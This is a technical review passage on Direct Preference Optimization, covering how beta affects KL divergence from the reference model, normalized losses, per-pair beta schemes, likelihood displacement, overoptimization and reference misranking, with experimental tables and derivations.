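The beta at which the peak occurs depends on the training set-up. In Kruzhilov's derivation, τ is a noise level divided by ηg², where η is the learning rate and g is the sensitivity of the margin to the weights. If nothing else changes, doubling the learning rate halves τ, which halves the beta at the peak and doubles the largest reachable margin.

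### A sweep from 0.0005 to 0.3

Kruzhilov tested the model's shape on the HelpSteer3 runs, which trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SGD for six passes through the data at the same peak learning rate. To measure KL divergence, Kruzhilov sampled eight responses from each trained policy for each of 256 validation prompts. The KL per token is the average log-ratio of policy to reference probability, divided by length.

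In the main comparison of four betas, the final KL per token was 0.04 at β = 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. The table below shows a denser sweep under the same protocol, using each run's best validation checkpoint. The last column gives the stopping margin for τ = 0.000637, the value that best fits the curve. Most rows average two to five runs, but each of the last two comes from a single run.

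| β | KL per token | Mean margin (nats) | Stopping margin in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0 |
| 0.0015 | 0.61 | 73 | 202 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 380 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 429 |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 | 385 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 269 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 45 | 171 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 103 |
| 0.075 | 0.066 | 22 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 0.019 | 15 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.010 | 12 | 21 |

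A KL of 1 nat per token is a large change. At that KL, the tokens the policy generates are, on a geometric average, 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference, and over 100 tokens this compounds to a factor of $e^{100}$.

From 0.3 down to 0.0025, every cut in beta raises the KL, as is usually assumed. Between 0.2 and 0.005, KL is roughly proportional to 1/β. Below 0.0025, KL falls as beta is lowered further. Someone who lowered beta from 0.01 to 0.001 to move the model further would have ended up with a model closer to the reference, at a KL of 0.35 instead of 0.54.

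The agreement between the model and the measurements is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same sweep, once from the position of the peak and once from the whole curve. The fit therefore tests only the curve's shape. The measured mean margins are also below the model's stopping margins, mostly by a factor of three or four. Kruzhilov expects such a gap because the formula gives an upper limit for a single pair, while the dataset contains pairs with very different margins.

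At β = 0.001, in the dead zone, the model predicts no movement, but the policy moved further in KL than the one at β = 0.02. A simpler explanation for the dead zone is that these runs were slow and ended early. As long as the sigmoid stays near 0.5, each SGD step adds about ηβg²/2 to the average margin. The learning rates of all steps in the sweep add up to about 0.91, and the sensitivity g was about 250 at the start. This gives final margins of 14 nats at β = 0.0005 and 28 nats at β = 0.001, close to the measured 16 and 28. A longer run or a higher learning rate would probably have moved both policies further.

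The table also shows that the margin is a poor substitute for measuring KL. The runs at β = 0.001 and β = 0.04 ended with almost the same mean margin, but the first run's KL was nearly three times the second's.

All of Kruzhilov's runs used LoRA on models with at most about four billion parameters, so the position of the peak may not carry over to larger models or full fine-tuning. The choice of SGD matters even more. AdamW cancels the multiplier at ordinary values of beta, so the stopping condition depends only on σ(−βΔ). By Kruzhilov's analysis, the stopping margin is then proportional to 1/β and has no peak, so with AdamW the reversal should appear only at betas far below those in common use.

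### Equal losses, different models

Choosing beta by picking the run with the lowest validation loss does not work for DPO, because the loss depends on beta and the margin only through their product. A margin of 100 nats at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 nats at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313.

Entire training runs can coincide in this way. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with SGD, using β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001 in one set of runs and β = 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.0005 in the other. Both sets have the same product of beta and learning rate, so their margins grow at the same speed at first. At β = 0.02, βΔ rises faster, so the loss falls sooner but the pairs also saturate sooner. The runs at β = 0.01 then reach the same βΔ, with margins about twice as large. The table gives averages over four seeds.

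| Passes through the data | Loss, β = 0.01 | Loss, β = 0.02 | KL per token, β = 0.01 | KL per token, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.554 | 0.552 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.526 | 0.531 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.521 | 0.522 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

The losses are nearly identical throughout, but the KL differs by a factor of about three. The models trained at β = 0.02 moved less and scored higher on two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, they reached a win rate of 62.4% after correction for answer length, against 48.6% at β = 0.01. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit, they scored 79.8%, against 78.2%.

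The judge was Qwen2.5-14B, so the win rates are not comparable with published AlpacaEval scores. The two sets of runs differ in learning rate as well as beta, so the gap in quality cannot be attributed to beta alone. Even so, a large difference between the models did not show up in the loss.

Kruzhilov repeated the comparison on other data and models, with one seed each. For a Ministral model with three billion parameters, the losses stayed within 0.01 of each other, while the KL differed by a factor of six to eight. On HelpSteer3, at betas of 0.05 and 0.1, the KL differed by a factor of about ten (0.085 and 0.008 nats per token), though both models stayed close to the reference. On HH-RLHF, the losses differed by up to 0.03 during training, so matching the product of beta and learning rate does not guarantee identical loss curves.

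Evaluating every run with the same beta avoids the problem. For the HelpSteer3 sweep, Kruzhilov computed −log σ of the policy's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses, without using the reference model or the training beta. This measure fell from 13.9 at β = 0.0005 to 9.9 near the peak, then rose to 13.8 at β = 0.3, in line with the margins. It can be used to compare how well runs separate the pairs, but measuring KL still requires samples from the policy.

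### The ordinary range of beta

Most published DPO models used betas between about 0.01 and 0.5, and in that range a lower beta usually moves the trained model further from the reference model. Two experiments from 2024 illustrate this. Both used small models from 2023 that are now outdated, but they cover the settings that people still use.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained all the weights of Pythia 2.8B at betas of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, on conversations and summaries of Reddit posts. They used the original DPO code with its default settings, so they presumably trained with RMSprop, which makes the multiplier hard to notice. Models trained at lower betas wrote longer answers. The chosen responses in the two datasets were only 5% and 8% longer than the rejected ones, but the DPO models' answers were about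 twice as long as those in the data.

To test whether length accounted for the movement, Park and colleagues added a length penalty, the term α(|y_w| − |y_l|), inside the sigmoid, where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. With this penalty, models trained at lower betas wrote answers of about the same length as plain DPO models at β = 0.5. Their KL divergence from the reference and their win rates were still significantly higher, so a lower beta had also moved them further in ways other than length.

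Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral 7B model and Tülu 2 7B on UltraFeedback and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 as the judge. They also measured the ranking accuracy of the implicit reward and of the policy on held-out pairs. The implicit reward ranks a pair correctly if the margin is positive, and the policy does so if it gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Scores in the table are length-controlled win rates in percent.

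| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: reward accuracy | Mistral: policy accuracy | Tülu 2: score | Tülu 2: reward accuracy | Tülu 2: policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | – | 43.5% | 8.50 | – | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 9.38 | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 9.96 | 77.8% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 10.46 | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 7.86 | 75.8% | 60.5% |
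| 0.005 | 12.36 | 76.6% | 70.4% | degenerate | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The accuracy of the implicit reward, which is the share of pairs that moved in the right direction, was about the same at every beta. But the policy's accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points as beta fell from 0.1 to 0.005. The policy can reverse the reference's ordering of a pair only if the margin exceeds the reference's initial preference for the rejected response, so larger margins at lower betas would explain the rise.

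Liu and colleagues compared token probabilities instead of measuring KL, which they considered hard to estimate because there are so many possible responses. They found that a lower beta increased the share of tokens whose probabilities changed greatly. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, and it lost more at lower betas. This made the answers longer, as in the experiments of Park and colleagues.

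Moving further from the reference improved the score only up to a point, which was β = 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tülu 2. At 0.01, Tülu 2 was worse than before DPO, and at 0.005 its output degenerated, although it ranked 68% of pairs correctly. The best β also depended on the reference model. It was 1.0 for both models when Liu and colleagues used a stronger reference model from the same family.

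### Beta as a ratio of KL weight to noise

Even if every run reached the exact optimum, beta alone would not determine the strength of the KL penalty, because it is the penalty's weight λ divided by the scale $s$ of the annotators' noise. Kruzhilov derives this ratio from annotators who perceive the reward of each response with an independent random error. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution with scale $s$, the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution, and the annotators prefer $y_w$ with probability

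$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{s}\right).$$

Under a KL penalty with weight λ, the optimal policy satisfies $r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\lambda\Delta$. Substituting this into the preference model gives a preference probability of σ(λΔ/$s$), so the loss depends on λ and $s$ only through their ratio, β = λ/$s$. No amount of preference data can separate the two, so a change in beta during a sweep can be read as a change in either the penalty weight λ or the assumed noise $s$.

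Suppose a team replaces its annotators with more careful ones whose errors are half as large, and keeps β = 0.1. The responses have the same rewards as before, so the same β now corresponds to a KL penalty half as strong. If 75% of the old annotators agreed on a pair, 90% of the new ones will. The optimal margin for that pair therefore rises from 11 to 22 nats with the same β.

### Removing the multiplier from the loss

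Kruzhilov's remedy for the effect on step size is a small change to the loss:

$$L_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)-\log 2}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}.$$

The formula is known as a centered softplus. Log 2 is the loss of a model that gives every preference a probability of 50%, so subtracting it makes the loss zero at the start of training. Dividing by beta removes the multiplier from the gradient, which becomes −σ(−βΔ). For any positive beta, the same models minimize the new loss and the DPO loss, since the two differ only by a constant factor and offset.

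In the stopping model, the condition is now σ(−βΔ) = τ, and the stopping margin becomes

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}.$$

For a fixed tolerance below one half, this margin always increases as beta decreases. As beta approaches zero, the loss approaches −Δ/2. At that limit, pairs never saturate and the loss has no lower bound. In Kruzhilov's experiments, training was less stable there than at any positive beta.

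The normalized loss also differs between runs that have the same DPO loss. The two pairs with a DPO loss of 0.313 have normalized losses of −38 and −19. In a three-pass version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the final normalized training losses were −17.5 at β = 0.01 and −9.0 at β = 0.02, a ratio close to the expected factor of two.

With SGD, the normalized loss gives the same steps as DPO if its learning rate is β times the DPO learning rate. Kruzhilov confirmed this on UltraFeedback, where the matched runs had AlpacaEval win rates of 49.4% and 63.4%, against 48.6% and 62.4% for ordinary DPO. On HelpSteer3, eight pairs of runs showed no statistically significant difference on any benchmark. Normalizing the loss lets developers vary beta without also changing the size of the first steps, but it is not meant to produce better models than well-tuned DPO. At ordinary betas, AdamW already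 keeps the size of the first steps mostly independent of beta, so its users benefit mainly from a loss they can compare between runs.

### Changing beta from pair to pair

Other methods keep the DPO loss but vary beta between pairs or during training. Most are presented as adjusting the strength of the KL penalty, but of those described here, only Chai's DualLoop-DPO sets beta from a measured KL divergence.

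Wu and colleagues choose one beta for each batch. Let $M_i$ be the implicit reward gap of pair $i$, computed with a base value β₀ that is typically 0.1. The batch then uses

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \left[1+\alpha\left(\overline{M}-M_0\right)\right]\beta_0,$$

where $\overline{M}$ is the batch average, $M_0$ is a running average over earlier batches and α is a constant between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a batch whose average gap is 1 above the running average gets a beta of 0.15. The method also filters out pairs with unusually large or small gaps. Wu and colleagues treat a large gap as a sign of an uninformative pair and raise beta to make the update more cautious. They considered a separate beta for each pair but found that it made training unstable. On Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they report improvements of more than 10% over DPO.

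The signal in this rule comes from the pairs in the dataset, so, like the loss, it does not measure KL. It also reflects the state of the policy as much as the quality of the data, because a pair's gap grows as the policy learns to separate the two responses.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, do set beta for each pair. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates whether training at a slightly lower or higher beta would have separated the pair better. Training extra models to find out would be far too expensive, but the optimal policies at different betas are related. From the formula for the optimal policy,

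$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda},$$

where λ is now just the factor by which beta changes. Lee and colleagues approximate this token by token, by mixing the scores that the two networks give to each possible next token. For the lower value β/(1+ε), they take (1+ε) times the policy's scores minus ε times the reference's. For the higher value β/(1−ε), they take (1−ε) times the policy's scores plus ε times the reference's. DPO computes both sets of scores anyway, so the estimate requires no further runs of either network.

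If the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows steadily as beta falls, the pair gets the lower beta. If the gap grows steadily as beta rises, the pair gets the higher beta. Otherwise, beta stays the same. The average beta over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

Applied to whole responses, the formula above gives a log-probability gap equal to the reference's gap plus λΔ, so lowering beta widens the gap exactly when the margin is positive. Apart from the effects of the token-by-token approximation, ε-DPO therefore lowers beta for pairs with a positive margin and raises it for misranked ones. This fits Lee and colleagues' observation that pairs assigned a higher beta have smaller implicit reward gaps on average. They point out that β-DPO does the opposite, raising beta when this gap is large.

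For a misranked pair, a higher beta always enlarges the gradient, so ε-DPO puts more weight on the pairs the model gets wrong. With ε-DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3% for DPO and 43.4% for β-DPO. Lee and colleagues took the results for the other methods from earlier papers. ε-DPO assumes that the current policy is already optimal for the current beta, which is false early in training. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is why larger values of ε gave worse results at the beginning of a run.

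Lee and colleagues measured KL in finished models and at checkpoints, but used it only to evaluate the models, not to choose beta during training. They trained Gemma 2 2B on human-rated conversations at betas from 0.01 to 0.5 and plotted win rate against KL. The best ε-DPO model had a higher win rate than the best DPO model.

He et al. fix each pair's beta before training. Language models rate, from 0 to 1, how large and how certain the difference in quality between the two responses is. The product of the two ratings sets beta between 0.03 and 0.3, with the highest values for pairs whose difference is both large and certain. On two of four models, the method achieved a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO with a tuned global beta.

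The method helps explain their reading of beta, because AdamW can cancel a multiplier that all pairs share but not differences between pairs in the same batch. At the start of training, ignoring differences in sensitivity, a pair with β = 0.3 has ten times the gradient of a pair with β = 0.03, so it pushes the model harder. Beyond a margin of about 10 nats, the pair with the lower beta has the larger gradient because the other is close to saturation. A high beta therefore enforces a preference quickly but stops at a smaller margin, which is how it can produce both a stronger early update and a tighter final constraint.

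Chai combines two adjustments in DualLoop-DPO. The fast one multiplies a base value of beta by 1 + 4H, where H is a measure of the model's uncertainty on the current batch. The slow one updates the base value after each step according to a running average of the KL divergence:

$$\beta_{\text{base}} \leftarrow \beta_{\text{base}}\,\exp\left(0.01\times\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{avg}}-0.04}{0.04}\right).$$

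If the average KL is twice the target of 0.04, the base value rises by 1% per step. If the KL stays near zero, the base value falls by 1% per step and takes about 70 steps to go from its initial 0.1 to the lower limit of 0.05.

Chai's controller raises beta when KL is too high, which restrains the policy only if a higher beta reduces drift. Chai claims in the introduction that a higher beta increases drift. If that were right, the controller would make excessive drift worse. The HelpSteer3 sweep supports raising beta to reduce drift in complete runs at ordinary betas. But a higher beta restrains the policy through saturation, and Chai's runs, at only 120 steps on about 300 pairs, may have been too short for the pairs to saturate. Raising beta may therefore do little to restrain the policy in such short runs.

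Chai reports that answers from a Qwen2.5 7B model trained with DualLoop-DPO won 86% of comparisons against the same model trained at a fixed beta of 0.2. Against β-DPO, the win rate was 91% with GPT-4o mini as the judge but only 64% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. All of these results come from one training seed. Chai does not explain how the method estimates KL and gives no KL values for the trained models, so the experiments do not show whether the controller kept the divergence near its target.

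## What goes wrong as the model leaves its reference

A model has to move away from its reference to improve, but beyond some distance its answers usually get worse. People use the term "reference drift" for three different problems. The policy can move so far from a frozen reference that it produces responses no annotator has judged. The reference can give the rejected response in a pair a higher probability than the chosen one from the start, so a policy that stays close to it also misranks the pair. And in methods that replace the reference during training, the reference itself moves. Ordinary DPO keeps its reference frozen, so it faces only the first two problems.

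### How an unlisted response can gain

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can improve while the chosen and the rejected response both lose probability. The lost probability must go to other responses, most of which are off-data, meaning they appear in no training pair.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, each a single token. The reference gives the chosen answer 50%, the rejected answer 40% and an off-data answer 10%. The table shows two policies after training on this one pair.

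| | Reference | Policy with separate scores | Policy with shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 50% | 84.6% | 8.3% |
| Rejected answer | 40% | 9.2% | 0.9% |
| Off-data answer | 10% | 6.2% | 90.8% |
| Margin Δ (nats) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| DPO loss at β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| KL from the reference (nats) | 0 | 0.28 | 1.82 |

Gradient descent can produce either policy. When each answer has its own adjustable score, the gradient raises the chosen answer's score, lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount and leaves the off-data answer's unchanged, so the chosen answer always becomes more probable.

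A language model shares features between answers. It represents the text so far as a vector $h$, the hidden embedding, and has a fixed-length vector $W_z$ for each token $z$, the token's unembedding. The token's score is the inner product of the two. When training adjusts $h$, it moves it in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The score of every token then changes in proportion to

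$$\langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l\rangle.$$

In the table, the chosen, rejected and off-data answers have the vectors (2, 1), (3, 0) and (1, 4). The difference $W_w - W_l$ is (−1, 1), and adding it to $h$ changes the three scores by −1, −3 and +3. The margin is −1 − (−3) = 2 nats, as with separate scores, but nearly all the probability goes to an answer that does not appear in the data.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives this relation and uses it to explain why similar pairs are the most dangerous. Whatever the chosen and rejected vectors share cancels in the difference. If they share a lot, the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token and may point towards a token with the opposite meaning.

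### When chosen responses lose probability

The average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall even though the loss improves, which Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Razin and colleagues tested how little training it takes for DPO to make a preferred response less likely. They used three models and prompts that each contained a statement, which the model had to agree or disagree with in one token. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times for each pair of preferred and rejected tokens. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained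 Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. When they trained the same model to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the tokens that gained were other spellings of "yes".

Earlier papers attributed the effect to limited model capacity, interference between training examples or the initial fine-tuning. None of these is necessary, since the effect appears with one prompt and one-token answers, and also in models trained without the initial fine-tuning.

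For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter too. Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts how strongly a pair will push down its own chosen response. Let $h^w_k$ be the model's hidden embedding just before the $k$-th token of the chosen response, and $h^l_k$ the same for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^w_k,\; \sum_k h^l_k \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h^w_k \Big\rVert^2.$$

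They tested the score by training models on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, taken from five points in the score's range. The higher a subset's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost, without exception. In the lowest-scoring subsets, the chosen responses gained probability. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the effect.

Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe prompts more often. They sampled two responses to each prompt and labeled refusals as preferred over compliance. The models already refused most of the prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and a separate reward model picked the better one. DPO reduced Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness.

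Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more pairs the rates fell again. Adding a supervised term that rewards the chosen response directly also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did. Since DPO often improves ordinary instruction following, Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be benign there.

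### Overoptimization in DPO

There is also a reason to expect chosen responses to lose probability in successful training. If supervised fine-tuning used the chosen responses, they resemble samples from the reference. Their average log-ratio is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

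which is a KL divergence with the two distributions swapped and a minus sign in front. Any movement away from the reference lowers it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), compares this quantity with the quality of the trained models. Quality first improves as the chosen responses lose probability and then declines.

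*The Importance of Online Data* adds that a fall in the probability of both responses in a pair can be desirable if both are mediocre. The policy may then generalize from the difference between them to a better response that is not in the data. Without useful generalization, the probability can just as easily move to a worse response.

The decline in quality is part of a pattern that researchers first measured in RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model in place of human annotators and trained a second, imperfect one on its labels. They then optimized a policy against the second model and tracked the first model's score. This "gold" score eventually falls when optimization goes too far, because the policy exploits the second model's errors.

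DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of beta. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence from the reference increased, win rates rose to a peak and then fell.

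The curve that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF also fitted these results. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence and two fitted constants $a$ and $b$, it gives quality as

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

Quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, where the derivative is zero, and falls as $d$ increases further. A parabola in $d$ fits about equally well, so the data are stronger evidence that quality rises and then falls than that it follows this particular formula.

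Runs whose settings allowed a large KL divergence reached their best win rate after a quarter of the data. Training on the rest made the models worse, although no pair had appeared twice. Overoptimization therefore differs from overfitting in which a model memorizes repeated examples.

The smallest model moved furthest from its reference and declined almost at once, while the largest was more resistant and, under IPO, showed little or no decline. A length penalty changed the curve but did not remove the peak, so longer answers are not the only cause of the decline.

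Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. Someone who watches only these standard training metrics can train well past the best checkpoint.

Rafailov and colleagues used small models that are now several years old, so the KL at which their quality peaked is weak evidence of where current models peak. They also varied KL by changing beta and training time, which affect more than the model's distance from its reference. The experiments show that quality commonly falls at high KL, but not that every nat of KL does equal damage.

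### Why the loss cannot enforce a KL limit

The DPO loss has no term for a response that appears in no pair. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt for which one annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ and another prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$. If the reference gives both responses the same probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. The loss is the same whether each has 50% or each has almost nothing and a third response has the rest.

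The loss does contain a kind of penalty for moving away from the reference. For small βΔ, expanding it gives

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta\Delta}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\Delta^2}{8}.$$

The term with Δ rewards separating the pair, and the term with Δ² pulls the margin back towards zero. Tang and colleagues derive such a squared penalty for their whole family of losses. This penalty averages over the responses in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence averages over the responses that the policy generates. Both are smallest when the policy equals the reference, but Tang and colleagues show, in an example with mixtures of Gaussian distributions, that gradient descent on the squared penalty may not reduce the KL divergence. In the three-answer example, the squared penalty is 0.005 for both policies at β = 0.1, although one policy's KL divergence is more than six times the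 other's.

*The Importance of Online Data* proves a theorem about coverage, meaning how well the data represent the responses that a policy might give. DPO is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only under global coverage, which requires a constant $C$ such that no candidate policy makes any response more than $C$ times as probable as the reference does. Online RLHF needs this bound only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference, because it samples from the policy and uses those samples to penalize the divergence.

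Without global coverage, a policy trained with DPO can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference. Suppose the reference in the three-answer example gave the off-data answer a probability of one in a million and divided the rest between the other two in the same proportion as before. The policy with shared features would have the same margin and loss, but its KL divergence would be about 12 nats instead of 1.8. As the reference's probability for the off-data answer approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit. Language models give every response some probability, so in practice the divergence stays finite, but the loss does not bound it.

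*The Importance of Online Data* proposes a hybrid method, HyPO, that includes an explicit KL penalty for this reason. On Reddit summaries, HyPO achieved a higher win rate and a lower KL divergence than DPO.

### A stronger penalty than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that even a properly enforced KL penalty is too weak. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so it grows slowly when the policy moves to responses about which the data contain little information. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by averaging the ratio itself:

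$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

In the example with a one-in-a-million answer, the KL divergence is 12 nats, while this coefficient is about 820,000. Apart from constants, the coefficient equals the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, so a χ² penalty directly penalizes poor coverage.

χ²-Preference Optimization combines a χ² penalty with the KL penalty and then derives its loss the same way as DPO. This changes one line of the loss, replacing $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At β = 0.1, a response with an implicit reward of 1 is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference in DPO, but only about 8 times as probable with the new loss.

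The new loss also depends on more than the margin. In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, it is 0.535 for the policy with separate scores and 0.592 for the policy with shared features, whereas the DPO loss is the same for both.

Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data their method needs depends on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, whereas comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reference model generated the responses. The second assumption is often false for public datasets. Huang and colleagues also prove that adding a supervised term to DPO does not give the same guarantee in general. Such a term can still help in particular cases, as it did in the refusal experiment, because the guarantee concerns the worst case.

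### Pairs that the reference misranks

Even a policy that stays close to its reference can be wrong, if the reference is. To describe this, it helps to split the margin into two gaps:

$$\Delta = \delta_\theta - \delta_{\text{ref}}, \qquad \delta_\pi = \log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi(y_l\mid x).$$

DPO optimizes the difference between the gaps, but the trained model generates text without the reference, so its ranking of the two responses depends only on $\delta_\theta$.

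Suppose the reference misranks a pair by 30 nats, so that $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ = −30. At β = 0.1, the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.047 by the time the policy gives both responses equal probability. If three out of four annotators prefer the chosen response, the optimal margin over the reference is 11 nats. The policy's own gap is then −19 nats, so the rejected response is still about 180 million times as probable as the chosen one. At β = 0.01, the optimal margin is 110 nats, and the policy's gap is 80 nats in favour of the chosen response.

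*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each. Throughout training, it sorted 1,000 training pairs by whether the reference and the current policy ranked them correctly. DPO rarely reversed a wrong ranking before the model began to overfit. The loss fell mainly because the gap widened between the two responses in pairs already ranked correctly.

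A better reference reduces the problem only somewhat. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* calls the early loss of gradient "premature satisfaction". It compared three references based on Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback training data, and even the best, which had already gone through preference training with SimPO, misranked about 45% of the pairs.

The reference can misrank a pair because of length alone, so this figure does not mean that it failed to distinguish better responses from worse ones in 45% of cases. The comparison used the total log-probability of each response, which every additional token lowers. If a chosen response is 30 tokens longer and each token lowers the total by about 1 nat, the extra length alone puts it about 30 nats behind the rejected response. The gradient still weakens on such pairs, because DPO uses the same totals.

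The proposed fix, Hybrid-DPO, ignores the reference whenever it misranks a pair (the paper shortens the name to HyPO, but the method is unrelated to the earlier HyPO). It replaces the margin by

$$\delta_\theta - \max(0,\, \delta_{\text{ref}}).$$

For the pair with a reference gap of −30, the weight at β = 0.1 now starts at 0.95 instead of 0.5, and falls only to 0.5 by the time the policy gives both responses equal probability. Pairs that the reference ranks correctly keep the ordinary DPO loss.

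The cleanest test trained Llama-3-8B from the same SFT model with identical settings and β = 0.01, changing only the loss.

| | DPO | DPO with a supervised term | Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs the policy ranks correctly | 55.9% | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 24.3% | 26.1% | 28.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 21.9% | 21.9% | 28.5% |

The paper's headline result, an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO, is larger because that version also uses a better reference and an additional target margin of 10 nats. It scored lower than DPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 49.7% against 54.7% for the Llama base model and 70.3% against 73.5% for the instruction-tuned one. Across six general benchmarks, its average was higher than DPO's in three of four settings.

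Hybrid-DPO relies on the labels being right. If an annotator mislabels a pair that the reference ranks correctly, the reference reduces the effect of the mistake in ordinary DPO. Hybrid-DPO treats the disagreement as an error in the reference and pushes the model harder towards the wrong answer.

### Does equivalence with RLHF depend on the reference?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, draw a more far-reaching conclusion from misranked pairs. They state that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if every pair in the data satisfies

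$$\delta_{\text{ref}} > -\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

The condition holds exactly when the RLHF-optimal policy favours the chosen response, because the formula for that policy gives a gap of $\delta_{\text{ref}} + (r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))/\beta$. In the example with a reference gap of −30, the reward difference adds 11 nats at β = 0.1, so the optimal gap is −19 and the condition fails.

The "if and only if" depends on two incompatible assumptions about the labels. The proof that the methods agree when the condition holds assumes that annotators disagree at the rates predicted by the Bradley–Terry model. Under that assumption, however, the RLHF optimum minimizes the expected DPO loss even when the condition fails. In the example, both methods end at a gap of −19.

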